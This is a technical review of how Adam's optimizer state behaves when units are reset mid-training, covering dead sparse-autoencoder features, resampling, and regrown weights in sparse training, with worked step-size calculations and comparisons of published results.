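
*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for SAEs of up to 16 million features. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of features died in the researchers' tests, but only 7 percent were dead in the largest SAE. The researchers credit two changes: initializing each feature's encoder row in the same direction as its decoder column, and adding an auxiliary loss called AuxK.

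For each input, AuxK trains the dead features with the largest pre-activations, usually 512, to reconstruct the main model's error. It adds the squared difference between that error and its reconstruction to the loss, with a weight of 1/32. This increases computation by only about 10 percent because both reconstructions use the same encoder pass.

Simon, Adams and Zou point out that AuxK gives no gradient to a feature whose sum is negative on every input, because it applies a ReLU before reconstructing the error. It does help features that are positive but never reach the top k, and keeps them from falling below zero later. In their simulations, this made a large difference at γ between 10 and 20 but little at 30 or more, where most of the negative features had been dead from the start.

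The features that AuxK does train have up-to-date moments, but the scale can still be wrong. Gao and colleagues declared a feature dead after 10 million tokens without firing, which is only 76 steps at their usual batch size of 131,072. By then v has kept 93 percent of its old value. If the auxiliary gradients are smaller than the old ones only by the factor of 32, the weights initially move by about α/32 per step. The old v takes about 6,900 steps, or 0.9 billion tokens, to fall to the level set by the new gradients. A feature that never fired before has no old v to slow its updates.

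When the feature returns to the top k, the mismatch reverses. A main-loss gradient 32 times as large as recent auxiliary gradients would immediately move a weight by about 2.2α, compared with 0.1α for a feature with a matching history. This is not much better than the 3.2α move after a full cold start.

ε also matters at these batch sizes. If a feature fires on one token in a batch of 131,072, averaging divides its gradient by 131,072. Gao and colleagues therefore lowered ε to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, and lowered it further in some of their largest runs.

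### A penalty for not firing

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), in the January issue, adds a small penalty for each feature that does not fire on an input. The SAE in question uses JumpReLU, which passes a sum through only if it exceeds a learned threshold e^t. The penalty is

```
λ_P Σ ReLU(e^t − f_i) ‖d_i‖,    with λ_P = 3 × 10⁻⁶
```

The formula as printed uses f_i, the activation after thresholding, which is zero for a silent feature and passes almost no gradient to the encoder. The name "pre-act loss" suggests that the formula should use the sum z_i instead. If so, every input on which the feature is silent pushes its bias upward.

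Adam scales this small gradient up, as it does with a weak penalty on large weights, so a dead feature's bias rises by about α at every step. Unlike AuxK, this works on features with negative sums. But the moments are then based only on the penalty's gradients. When the feature starts firing, its first gradient from the reconstruction loss is likely to be far larger than those averaged in v, and the feature gets the usual 3.2α jump.

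Anthropic called the penalty "extremely helpful in reducing dead features", but had not tested all its training choices separately. In the same setup, Anthropic used a sample of data to set each encoder bias so that about 10,000 features fired on each input at the start, which also compensated for a large activation mean. A feature that starts this way gets ordinary gradients early and never needs reviving.

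### Changing the optimizer

Practitioners have reported informally that the Muon and Signum optimizers fixed their problems with dead features and cut training time by about half, though other changes may have contributed. Gradually lowering k reportedly also helped, although Simon, Adams and Zou warn that this can kill features. In one experiment with several stacked TopK layers, the number of dead units still grew with the number of layers under Muon, and a lower learning rate reduced dead units to around 3 percent.

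*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that Muon sometimes converged up to five times faster than Adam on a related kind of autoencoder. This supports the claim about speed but does not show whether Muon keeps units from dying.

Muon keeps a running average M of the gradients for a whole weight matrix and replaces it with an approximation of the nearest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and of unit length. For an encoder with more features than inputs, the update is approximately

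```
M (MᵀM)^(−1/2)
```

If a feature's row in M is zero, its row in the update is zero too, so Muon does not revive a dead feature by itself. However, Muon scales the update using the whole matrix and keeps no separate v for each weight that could decay while the feature is silent. A row of the update can have a length of at most 1. With 131,072 features and 4,096 inputs, that is 5.7 times the typical length, so spikes are still possible but bounded. Muon works only on matrices, so the encoder biases usually stay under Adam, with the problems already described.

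Signum moves each weight by α in the direction given by the sign of m. It has no v either, but a newly silent feature drifts for much longer than under Adam, because every weight keeps moving by α per step until its m reaches zero. If m starts at 10⁻⁶ and shrinks by ten percent per step, it takes about 700 steps to fall below 10⁻³⁸, near the limit of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the drift lasts at least that long. This might carry some features back into use and others further away.

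Google DeepMind made a smaller change in 2024, setting Adam's β₁ to 0 by default, and found that it sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. Setting β₁ to 0 removes drift because m is then just the latest gradient. But the first nonzero gradient after a long run of zeros moves a weight by 32α in one step, whereas the usual β₁ of 0.9 would spread about the same movement over several dozen steps.

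### The case for resampling

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE can get stuck with one feature doing the work of several while others sit unused. Resampling can help with this problem, which none of these gradients address directly.

Their smallest example has two perpendicular input directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two features. Only the feature with the larger sum may fire. The first feature fires on both inputs and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the second is dead. The total squared error is 1, but every gradient is zero, because changing the first feature to reconstruct one input better would make the other reconstruction worse by as much, and the second feature never fires. With no gradients, no choice of Adam's moments would help.

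New weights can break the deadlock. If the dead feature gets the encoder row (1.1, 0) and the decoder column (1, 0), it takes over the first input and the error immediately drops from 1 to 0.51. The other feature can then specialize in the second input.

Tang and colleagues prove that such traps are common. In their simplified model, any achievable division of the true features among the SAE's features has a corresponding "partial minimum" with a positive loss, provided at least one SAE feature responds to several true features. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss as long as the same features fire on the same inputs. The theorem does not require dead features, and it does not guarantee that resampling will lead to a better solution.

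They also trained SAEs with 131,072 features on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 30,000 steps. The run with resampling after 5,000 steps ended with a lower loss than the run without it. This is good evidence that resampling can help, but weaker evidence that it helps by moving the SAE out of a partial minimum, since reviving dead features could lower the loss even if the SAE had not been stuck in one.

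By contrast, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 reported that the team no longer used resampling or ghost grads, because fewer than 1 percent of features were dead at the end of training. The new setup initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, raised the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 5 percent of training, let the decoder columns vary in length, and limited the size of the gradients. Resampling did not improve the loss, though Anthropic thought resampling low-value live features might still be worthwhile.

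The two results are compatible. Resampling can only recover the capacity that dead features waste, and there is little to recover when fewer than 1 percent of features are dead.

### Choosing by cause

A check before training separates the geometric causes from the rest. It requires γ, the number of features that never fire on about 100,000 inputs, and the effective rank, which measures how many directions share the variance. Simon, Adams and Zou normalize each token before computing γ and the effective rank, so that differences in token size do not distort them.

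| What the run shows | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Many features dead at step 0, γ well above 1 | large activation mean | start b_d at the geometric median |
| Many still dead after centering, effective rank below about 2% of the dimensions | variance in too few directions | whiten the data, or start features in the high-variance directions |
| Features start alive and die as the sparsity penalty rises | sparsity pressure | a weaker penalty or a slower increase |
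| Features die just after a large update that follows a long silence | decayed v | SparseAdam, a lower β₂, or Muon |
| Features remain dead, with positive sums that never reach the top k | no place in the top k | AuxK |
| Features remain dead, with negative sums on every input | no gradient, even from AuxK | resampling, or a penalty for not firing |

The first four causes should be fixed before resampling, because they can also kill reinitialized features. If resampled features die again at the same rate, the cause is probably still present, and another reset is unlikely to help. If only a percent or so of the features are dead, leaving them alone is reasonable. Resampling is most useful when a substantial share remains dead after these fixes and the SAE still reconstructs some inputs badly.

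## Working out the first steps under each choice of state

Adam's equations give a weight's exact path after a reset if its new gradients follow a simple pattern. The step sizes below are calculated this way, not measured in training runs. They show which error each option can cause and how large that error can get.

### The worked example

Suppose a programmer overwrites a weight late in training, when bias correction based on the global step has a negligible effect. Adam uses its default settings, and ε is negligible. The old moments are m = 0.3 and v = 1. Every gradient after the overwrite is −1, so the steps should be positive, meaning that they increase the weight.

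One formula covers most cases. Let c be the m at the reset divided by √v, with a minus sign if m opposes the new gradient. Let r be the size of the new gradient divided by √v. Then

```
k-th step = α × ( c·0.9ᵏ + r·(1 − 0.9ᵏ) ) / √( 0.999ᵏ + r²·(1 − 0.999ᵏ) )
```

*Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) proves this for c = 1, where the gradient had been constant and then suddenly changed size. In the example, keeping the state means c = −0.3 and r = 1. Borrowing means c = 0, with r set by the borrowed v. Zeroing both moments under the global step is the limit of very large r. Using a local step instead multiplies the zeroed result by a further correction.

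| Update after the reset | Keep, gradient −1 | Keep, gradient −0.01 | Zero, global step | Zero, local step | Borrow, v of the right size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.17 | −0.27 | 3.16 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.24 | 4.25 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.22 | 4.95 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 0.63 | −0.08 | 6.57 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 3.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
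| Net distance after 1,000 updates | 988 | 10 | 1,997 | 1,000 | 991 |

All entries are in units of α.

### Keeping the old moments

With a gradient of −1, the first update gives m = 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.17, which still has the old sign. The second gives 0.053 and the third −0.052. The weight therefore moves the wrong way for two steps, then turns around and is past its starting point by the fifth. Over 1,000 updates, the old m reduces progress by about 12α, which hardly matters.

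The leftover m does much more harm if the new gradients are smaller than the old ones. The weight moves in the wrong direction for ln(1 + |c|/r) / 0.105 steps, rounded down, which is 32 steps for a gradient of −0.01. During these steps and shortly after, the leftover m pushes the weight 2.7α in the wrong direction. Because √v is still close to 1, the new gradient moves the weight back by only about 0.01α per step, so the weight doesn't recover until about update 260.

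The steps then grow very slowly, reaching 0.016α after 1,000 updates, 0.1α after 4,600 and 0.7α after 9,200, by which point what remains of the old v has shrunk to the size of the new squared gradients. The new unit is starved because Adam divides its useful gradients by a scale computed from the old unit's gradients. Zeroing m while keeping v prevents the drift but not this starvation.

Both problems occur only when the optimizer state is recent, as it is for a dormant neuron or a feature declared dead after a few hundred steps. After a longer period without gradients, the risk is overshoot instead. For example, after 2,440 steps with zero gradient, new gradients as large as the old ones produce steps of up to 2.8α.

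### Zeroing the moments under the global step

If both moments start at zero and the gradient is a constant g, then after k updates

```
m = (1 − 0.9ᵏ) g
v = (1 − 0.999ᵏ) g²
k-th step = α × (1 − 0.9ᵏ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵏ)
```

The first step is 0.1α/√0.001 ≈ 3.16α, which Xiao and colleagues also derive for regrown weights. The size of the gradient g cancels, so tiny gradients cause the same cold start as large ones.

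The steps then get larger for a while. At first m grows in proportion to k, but √v grows only in proportion to √k, so the step is roughly 3.16α × √k. The step peaks at 6.57α on the twelfth update, then falls because m levels off near g while v keeps growing. After about twenty updates, m is close to g, but v is still at 2 percent of its final value.

This peak exceeds Kingma and Ba's limit on Adam's steps, which is 3.16α at the default settings. Their limit holds for one nonzero gradient after a long run of zeros, but not for several in a row. In *On a Conjecture Regarding the Adam Optimizer*, Akrout and Tweed (2021) proved a limit that holds for every sequence of gradients, which is 7.27α at the default settings. The worst case is a gradient that grows by 11 percent per step, so a constant gradient comes within about 10 percent of this limit.

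Over the first 1,000 updates, the weight travels 1,997α instead of 1,000α. Much of the excess comes early, as the weight travels 55α in the first ten updates and 466α in the first hundred. Suppose a decoder column has unit length and 512 entries, and the learning rate is 0.001. If all the entries keep moving in a direction at right angles to the column, ten updates turn it by 51 degrees, compared with 13 degrees with a local step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the cold start would turn it by only 7 degrees, so whether a given multiple of α is harmless can depend on the learning rate.

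The size of the first step also depends on when the reset happens. At global step 1,000, bias correction still reduces the first step from 3.16α to 2.5α. At step 100, it reduces it to about α. The first step reaches the full 3.16α only when the reset happens several thousand steps into a run.

Without bias correction, Adam puts every weight through the same curve at the start of training, and two groups have tried this. Kingma and Ba trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and regenerate data, and saw instability in the first epochs when β₂ was close to 1.

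Laing and Orvieto (*Simplifying Adam*, 2025) trained a language model with 160 million parameters. At the default β₁ and β₂, removing bias correction made results worse when the learning rate was constant. When the learning rate rose gradually over the first tenth of training, the best result was the same with and without bias correction, but getting it without correction depended more on choosing a good learning rate. In their image classifiers, removing bias correction made no qualitative difference under either schedule.

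A network can evidently survive a cold start, especially at a low learning rate. But a mid-training reset usually comes after the initial warm-up, so the language model with a constant learning rate is the closer comparison. It is still not very close, because all of that model's weights were new, while a reset unit joins an already trained network.

### Zeroing the moments and starting a local step

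With a local step count, Adam's bias correction divides out the factors 1 − 0.9ᵏ and 1 − 0.999ᵏ, so every step has size α under a constant gradient. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the same calculation for the start of training.

Akrout and Tweed also proved that, for the same gradients, the corrected step is never larger than the uncorrected one if β₂ is at least 2β₁ − β₁². With β₁ = 0.9, β₂ must be at least 0.99, which the default satisfies.

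Real gradients are noisy, and the noise changes the step sizes. Suppose each gradient has the same size but a random sign. A mature weight then takes a typical (root mean square) step of 0.23α, because the gradients mostly cancel in m. A newly reset weight has no earlier gradients to cancel its first one. The typical steps are as follows.

| Update after the reset | Zero, global step | Zero, local step | Borrow, v of the right size |
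|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.01 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2.16 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Even with a local step, the first update is 4.4 times the size of a mature weight's, and its direction is random. The correction for m assumes a constant gradient, so it overcorrects when the gradients are mostly noise. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, traced the large early updates of a small GPT-2 model mainly to this effect. With a global step, the first update is 13.8 times the size of a mature weight's.

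Their remedy was to drop the correction for m. For a reset, this means using the local step only for v. The steps under a constant gradient are then 0.10α, 0.19α, 0.27α and so on, the same as with a perfectly chosen borrowed v, and under pure noise they never exceed the mature size. This variant needs no guess about the new gradients. In theory, it looks better than the standard local step, though it makes about 9α less progress under a constant gradient.

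Kosson and colleagues also found that limiting the size of the updates did not by itself remove the need for learning-rate warm-up. One reason they give is that an update's effect depends on its size relative to the weights. A new encoder row a fifth as long as its neighbours turns about five times as far for the same small step, so a step of α can still be too large for it.

When a unit rarely fires, starting its local count at the reset lets the bias correction fade before the first nonzero gradient arrives. A first gradient at the 1,000th local step moves the weight by 2.5α, and if the gradient then stays steady, the updates peak at 5.2α. Starting the count at the first nonzero gradient avoids this.

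### Borrowing moments from live units

Borrowing usually sets m to zero and takes v from the live units, for example by averaging v over all live features at the same position in the encoder row. Under the global step, the outcome depends on r, the size of the new gradients relative to the square root of the borrowed v.

| Update after the reset | v 100 times too large (r = 0.1) | v right (r = 1) | v 100 times too small (r = 10) |
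|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 4.86 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 3.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

If the borrowed v matches the new gradients, m builds up over a few dozen updates and the steps rise smoothly to α. If v is too large, the unit's steps are too small. If v is too small, the steps overshoot α, peaking at 5.1α when the new gradients are ten times the assumed size. Borrowing v therefore helps much less against overshoot than one would expect from the small first step.

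The mean v of the live units is likely to be too large when a few of them dominate it. Suppose one live unit in a hundred has gradients 100 times as large as the others'. Its v is then 10,000 times as large, and the mean v is about 101 times that of a typical unit. A new unit with typical gradients would start with steps of 0.01α and would need about 4,600 updates for the excess to fade. Using the median v would avoid this problem.

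The average is likely to be too small when the new unit gets unusually large gradients. This could happen in resampling, where a new feature starts on badly reconstructed inputs and may therefore get larger gradients than an established feature that fires equally often.

Another option is to set a weight's v to the square of its own first gradient. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) proposes this initialization for the start of training and calls it GI-Adam. It gives r = 1 without any guessing if the gradient is constant. With noisy gradients, the first one may be unrepresentative, and if it is a tenth of the usual size, the step reaches the same peak of about 5α.

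### Comparing the risks

| Option | Wrong direction | Starvation | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | yes, if m is fresh | yes, if new gradients are smaller than the old | yes, after a long silence or if new gradients are much larger |
| Zero, global step | only from noise | no | yes, up to 6.6α under a steady gradient |
| Zero, local step | only from noise | no | slight, unless the unit first fires long after the count starts |
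| Borrow v, zero m | only from noise | yes, if v is too large | yes, if v is too small |

The errors differ in how long they last. A wrong direction corrects itself within a few dozen updates. Overshoot is strongest in the first hundred updates and mostly over after 2,000. Starvation can last for most of a short run, and it is harder to notice because a slow unit causes no spike in the loss. By these calculations, the local step is the safest default because it is the only choice that avoids large errors without requiring information about how the old and new gradients compare.

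### Other values of β₁ and β₂

With β₁ at zero, the old m cannot push the weight in the wrong direction. But zeroing v while keeping the global step count makes the first step about 32α, as it would be after a long run of zero gradients. If the gradient stays constant, the step falls to 10α at the tenth update and 3.2α at the hundredth.

With a local step, every update still has size α if the gradient is constant. Zhang and Liu (2021), in *On the Distributional Properties of Adaptive Gradients*, analyzed noisy gradients drawn from a normal distribution, using a plain average in place of Adam's running one. The first update is always exactly α or −α. Later updates spread out into a bell curve, but their root mean square stays at α.

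Lowering β₂ shortens both the overshoot and the starvation. With β₁ at 0.9, the figures are as follows.

| β₂ | First step, zero and global | Largest step, zero and global | Updates for a kept v to fade, gradients 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3.16α | 6.57α | 9,200 |
| 0.99 | 1.00α | 2.13α | 920 |
| 0.95 | 0.45α | 1.10α | 180 |
| 0.9 | 0.32α | α | 87 |

With β₂ at 0.95, a common choice for language models, the cold start almost disappears, so a local step helps little when the gradient is steady.

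When β₁ = β₂, the step cannot exceed α, because each past gradient has the same weight in both averages and the square of an average cannot exceed the average of the squares. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) contains a proof along these lines. The argument covers kept, zeroed and borrowed moments, provided that m² ≤ v at the reset.

Setting β₁ = β₂ also affects the size of a unit's steps while it is learning. Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why β₁ = β₂ Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, show that when a gradient's size changes gradually, Adam's step contains a term proportional to the difference between the memory lengths of m and v. At the default settings, a gradient that grows by 0.1 percent per step eventually leads to steps of 1.7α, because v lags behind. With both values at 0.9, the steps stay at α. So at the default settings, a new unit whose gradients grow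 as it learns could take oversized steps long after the cold start, whichever option the programmer chose.

But setting β₁ and β₂ equal does not remove the old state. The analysis by Fernández-Hernández and colleagues has a separate term for the moments at the start of the period, and a reset changes the gradient abruptly. If a unit with m = 0.3 and v = 1 receives no new gradients, lowering β₂ from 0.999 to 0.9 increases the drift from the old m from 2.7α to 5.5α, because √v then shrinks along with m. Changing β₂ also affects every live unit, which is a large change if the aim is only to fix resets.

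### Epsilon when gradients are tiny

The effect of ε depends on how it compares with the size of the gradient. For zeroed moments under the global step and a constant gradient, the steps are

| ε divided by the gradient's size | First step | Largest step | Step in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16α | 6.57α | 1.00α |
| 0.1 | 0.76α | 3.65α | 0.91α |
| 1 | 0.10α | 0.82α | 0.50α |
| 10 | 0.01α | 0.10α | 0.09α |

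Setting ε to a tenth of the gradient's size cuts the first step by three quarters, but later steps still peak at 3.65α, so checking only the first step would miss the overshoot. Removing the overshoot entirely requires an ε nearly as large as the gradients, which also slows all later learning.

With a local step, ε has the same effect at every update as it does in the long run. With a kept or borrowed v, the denominator starts out larger, so ε matters less at first unless that v is tiny.

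The default ε of 10⁻⁸ is a tenth of the gradient's size when the gradient is 10⁻⁷. Ellis and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers commonly use 10⁻⁵, which is a tenth of a gradient of 10⁻⁴. In some networks ε dominates even for live units, as in a convolutional network where Kingma and Ba saw v vanish after a few epochs. A reset there would cause little overshoot, but no choice of moments would bring the steps up to α.

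### Gradient clipping

Clipping scales a gradient down when it exceeds some limit, but it does not shrink the first step of a cold start. With zeroed moments, the first gradient determines both m and v, so halving it halves both m and √v and leaves the step at 3.16α.

Clipping can help with a kept or borrowed v because it reduces r. But it usually limits the length of the whole gradient, and one unit contributes little to that length. In an SAE with 4,096 features and 512 inputs, each feature has 1,025 of the 4.2 million parameters. If one feature's gradients are ten times as large as the others', they raise the total length by only 1.2 percent, so clipping would hardly reduce them.

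It works better to limit the step itself by capping |m/√v| at 1 for recently reset weights. A steady gradient then gives a step of exactly α at every update, even with zeroed moments and the global step count. This matches the result of using a local step count without needing a bias-correction counter, but the cap has to stay on for a few thousand updates.

### A learning-rate ramp after the reset

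A ramp multiplies the steps of the reset weights by a factor that rises from near zero to one over W updates. The W required depends on the step count. With a local step count, ten updates are enough for m to average several gradients before the weight moves at full speed. Xiao and colleagues use a ten-update ramp with a local step count in sparse training.

With the global step count, a ten-update ramp ends just before the cold-start steps reach their peak size. The ramp cuts the first step from 3.16α to 0.32α, but the tenth is still 6.5α and the twelfth, the largest, is 6.57α. The distance covered in 1,000 updates drops only from 1,997α to 1,975α.

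A ramp meant to cover the cold start has to last until v approaches its steady value. *Ranger21* (2021), which combines several optimizer techniques, warms up a whole network over 2/(1 − β₂) updates, or 2,000 at the default β₂. The same ramp would keep every step below about 1.1α for a reset unit with zeroed moments and the global step. It would also slow the unit down, so that it moves a total of about 380α in the first 1,000 updates.

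If the moments are kept, ramping up the learning rate over ten updates reduces the drift caused by the old m from 2.7α to 1.8α, because much of m decays while the learning rate is low. The ramp has no effect on the old v, so it doesn't help a starved unit.

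## What sparse training shows about weights switched back on

Sparse training restarts weights much more often than resampling or recycling does. Xiao and colleagues switched on a new batch of weights every hundred steps when training their language models. In a 350-million-parameter model with a fifth of its connections active, each batch contained about 12 million weights. If the cold start does real damage, it should be visible in these runs.

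### The prune-and-regrow cycle

The density of a sparse network is the share of its connections that are active. In each round of changes, the training program prunes the active weights closest to zero. Methods differ mainly in how they choose which inactive weights to switch on in their place.

*Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity* (Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET). After each pass through the training data, SET removes 30 percent of a layer's weights and adds the same number of new connections in random places.

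*Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) introduced RigL. Every 100 steps, RigL computes the gradient for all weights, including missing ones, and switches on the missing ones with the largest gradients. The share of weights it replaces usually starts at 30 percent and falls during training. On ImageNet, a standard photograph-labeling test, a network with 80 percent of its weights missing reached 70.6 percent accuracy with fixed connections, 72.9 percent with SET and 74.6 percent with RigL.

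RigL starts each new weight at zero, which leaves the network's output unchanged at first. Evci and colleagues also tried random values and small values along the gradient, but neither did better. Sundar and Dwaraknath (2021), in *[Reproducibility Report] Rigging the Lottery*, also used zero in their replication. So did *Dynamic Sparse Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which chooses at random which weights to regrow.

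Sparse momentum, described in *Sparse Networks from Scratch* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2019), uses the optimizer's state to choose which weights to switch back on. It keeps a running average of the gradient for every weight, including the missing ones. After each pass through the data, it switches on the missing weights whose averages are largest in size. The published algorithm has no step that clears these averages, so a regrown weight starts with the momentum that got it selected.

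A missing weight stays at zero, so its recent gradients were computed at exactly the value from which it restarts. Its momentum is therefore not stale in the way a dead unit's is. The drawback is that the program must compute and store an average for every missing weight at every step.

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer compared this rule with random growth. Random growth raised the error by 7.3 percentage points on ImageNet with 10 percent of the weights active, but lowered it by 0.2 points on a smaller image task. The two methods bring back different weights, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the momentum those weights return with is useful.

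Averaging gradients over many steps may add little even when choosing which weights to switch back on. When Evci and colleagues varied the averaging coefficient in sparse momentum, using only the latest gradient worked as well as the usual coefficient of 0.9, though 0.99 worked best. They suspected that their large batches of 4,096 images had made single gradients unusually reliable.

### What SET and RigL leave unreported

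Evci and colleagues specify a regrown weight's starting value but not its optimizer state. The main description of SET also omits the optimizer state, as does the documentation for Mocanu's released code, *sparse evolutionary artificial neural networks*. According to that documentation, the SET paper's results for multilayer and convolutional networks came from variants of an implementation that keeps full-size weight arrays and masks the missing entries.

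The omission mattered little in the original image experiments, which used SGD with momentum. That optimizer doesn't divide by √v, so an empty m makes the first steps too small instead of too large. Evci and colleagues used Adam, however, for a small recurrent language model. RigL beat the other sparse training methods on that model but did not match gradual pruning of a full network, and SET improved only slightly with longer training. A cold start could have contributed to these results, but no experiment tested this.

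Under Adam, the state of a regrown weight depends on how the program stores missing weights.

| What the program does | State of a regrown weight |
|---|---|
| masks the weights but gives Adam every gradient | up to date |
| masks the gradients too and keeps full-size arrays | decaying since the weight was pruned, or zero if it was never active |
| stores state only for active weights | zero |

These differences can be large, even between two correct implementations of SET. Suppose the density is 0.2 and the program randomly replaces a fifth of the active weights every 100 steps. A pruned weight then waits about 2,000 steps on average before it returns. If the program has kept the weight's decaying state, v is still 14 percent of its old value after 2,000 steps, and a gradient of the old size moves the weight by 0.27α. If the program has discarded the state, the same gradient moves it by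 3.16α.

Such differences might help explain why published results conflict. In *JaxPruner*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) trained T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter language model, with Adam and 80 percent of its weights missing. Its loss was 3.21 with fixed connections, 3.13 with SET and 3.10 with RigL. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues at the same density, both methods did worse than fixed connections.

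Lee and colleagues' example code masks the weights after each update and shows no step that clears the moments. If Adam received gradients for the switched-off weights in the runs, those weights had no cold start when they were switched back on. But Lee and colleagues also replaced a smaller share of weights at a time, starting at 10 percent and decreasing, and trained a different kind of model on a different task, so how optimizer state was stored is only one possible explanation.

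### Loss spikes in language models

Xiao and colleagues trained models with the LLaMA architecture on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. With both SET and RigL, the loss jumped after each round of pruning and regrowth, then gradually recovered. The jumps were larger in larger models and when each round changed more weights.

One experiment tested two possible causes of the spike in a 240-million-parameter model at density 0.25, with a round of changes at step 300. Pruning weights without regrowing any produced no spike, so removing weights was not the cause. When weights were regrown with their Adam state preserved, the spike shrank substantially or vanished, which points to the missing moments as the cause.

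The ablation isolates the cause well, but it covers only one early point in training. At step 300, bias correction under the global step still reduces the cold start, to 1.6α on the first update and about 3.4α at its peak. The learning rate was also still warming up, at most 30 percent of its maximum. A cold start later in the run would therefore be larger. The paper does not explain how the program obtained a preserved state for weights that had never been active, which would matter to anyone reproducing the result.

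Preserving the state of all missing weights also takes more memory. At density 0.2, storing moments for every weight takes five times as much memory as storing them only for active weights. To save this memory, Xiao and colleagues' method, Sparse Memory-Efficient Training (SMET), discards a weight's state when pruning it. When the weight regrows, SMET gives it zero moments, a local step count and a learning rate that rises linearly over ten steps.

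SMET also raises the whole model's learning rate by dividing it by the square root of the density, which makes it 2.24 times as high at density 0.2. The reasoning is that each neuron in a sparse network has fewer active inputs, so it can take larger steps.

### How much of the improvement comes from optimizer state

The main comparison used a 350-million-parameter model trained for 20,000 steps. The scores are perplexities (the exponential of the average loss per token), so lower is better.

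| Method | Density 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed connections | 22.90 | 23.55 | 25.40 | 27.44 |
| SET | 24.71 | 26.38 | 27.87 | 28.96 |
| SET with local step and ramp | 22.52 | 24.08 | 25.59 | 27.67 |
| SET with higher learning rate | 24.79 | 25.05 | 26.53 | 28.20 |
| SMET (all three changes) | 21.61 | 22.93 | 23.93 | 25.85 |
| RigL | 25.75 | 27.83 | 28.85 | 29.90 |
| SMET with RigL's choice of weights | 22.52 | 24.01 | 24.78 | 26.50 |

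The second and third rows differ in whether the restart was handled properly. At density 0.2, the local step and ramp lowered SET's perplexity from 27.87 to 25.59. The gain was about the same at densities 0.5 and 0.3, but only 1.3 points at 0.1. This is the strongest evidence from sparse training that how new weights are treated affects the final model as well as the loss curve.

However, the local step and ramp only brought SET roughly level with fixed connections. With both, SET did better than fixed connections at density 0.5 and slightly worse at the other three densities. The paper gives one number per setting with no measure of variation between runs, so the smallest gaps could be noise.

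SMET's clear lead over fixed connections appears only with the higher learning rate. The table has no run with fixed connections at that rate, and according to the paper, only the dynamic methods departed from the shared settings. Some of the lead could therefore come from a better learning rate for all the weights. The higher rate helped ordinary SET at three of the four densities, even though it enlarged the cold-start steps. This suggests the original rate was too low for the established weights.

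The full method improved RigL by 3.2 to 4.1 points and SET by 3.1 to 3.9. RigL still did worse at every density than SET, which chooses weights at random, so the cold start does not explain the gap between them in these models.

The pattern also held for a 600-million-parameter Qwen model trained on another collection of web text. At density 0.25, SMET reached 19.84, compared with 20.83 for fixed connections, 23.40 for SET and 25.09 for RigL. The full method therefore works beyond LLaMA and C4, but the experiment did not test its components separately.

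### Separating the local step from the ramp

Xiao and colleagues always describe the local step and the ramp together, and their ablation combines the two in one row. They report no direct comparison in the main text or the appendices. The closest experiment varies the ramp's length at density 0.2. Ten steps worked best, and longer ramps brought no further benefit.

A calculation suggests the two serve different purposes. It assumes that a fifth of a layer's active weights have just regrown, the others have mature moments, and all gradients are pure noise. The table compares the length of the layer's whole update with its normal length, using the typical step sizes under noise.

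| Treatment of the regrown weights | First update | Tenth update |
|---|---|---|
| Global step | 6.2 times normal | 4.3 |
| Global step and ramp | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Local step | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Local step and ramp | 0.9 | 1.1 |

With a global step, the regrown fifth of the weights accounts for 98 percent of the squared length of the first update, so most of that update is noise in the newest weights. A ten-step ramp only postpones the problem, as it does with a steady gradient. A local step removes most of the excess within ten updates but still doubles the length of the first one, and adding the ramp prevents that doubling. If training gradients are mostly noise, the local step should account for most of the improvement and the ramp for less.

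The paper's own explanation of the local step is less convincing. It derives an upper limit on the update size that grows roughly as α√k, where k is the local step, and interprets this as an implicit warm-up. But the updates themselves stay at α under a steady gradient and shrink under pure noise, so the local step provides no warm-up of its own.

The experiments also did not test a simpler remedy, lowering β₂. All the models used a β₂ of 0.999, and a value of 0.95 would nearly remove the cold start by itself. If this change alone improved SET's perplexity as much as the local step and ramp did, the extra counters would be unnecessary. A lower β₂ would also affect every established weight, so the comparison would need a run with fixed connections at the same β₂.

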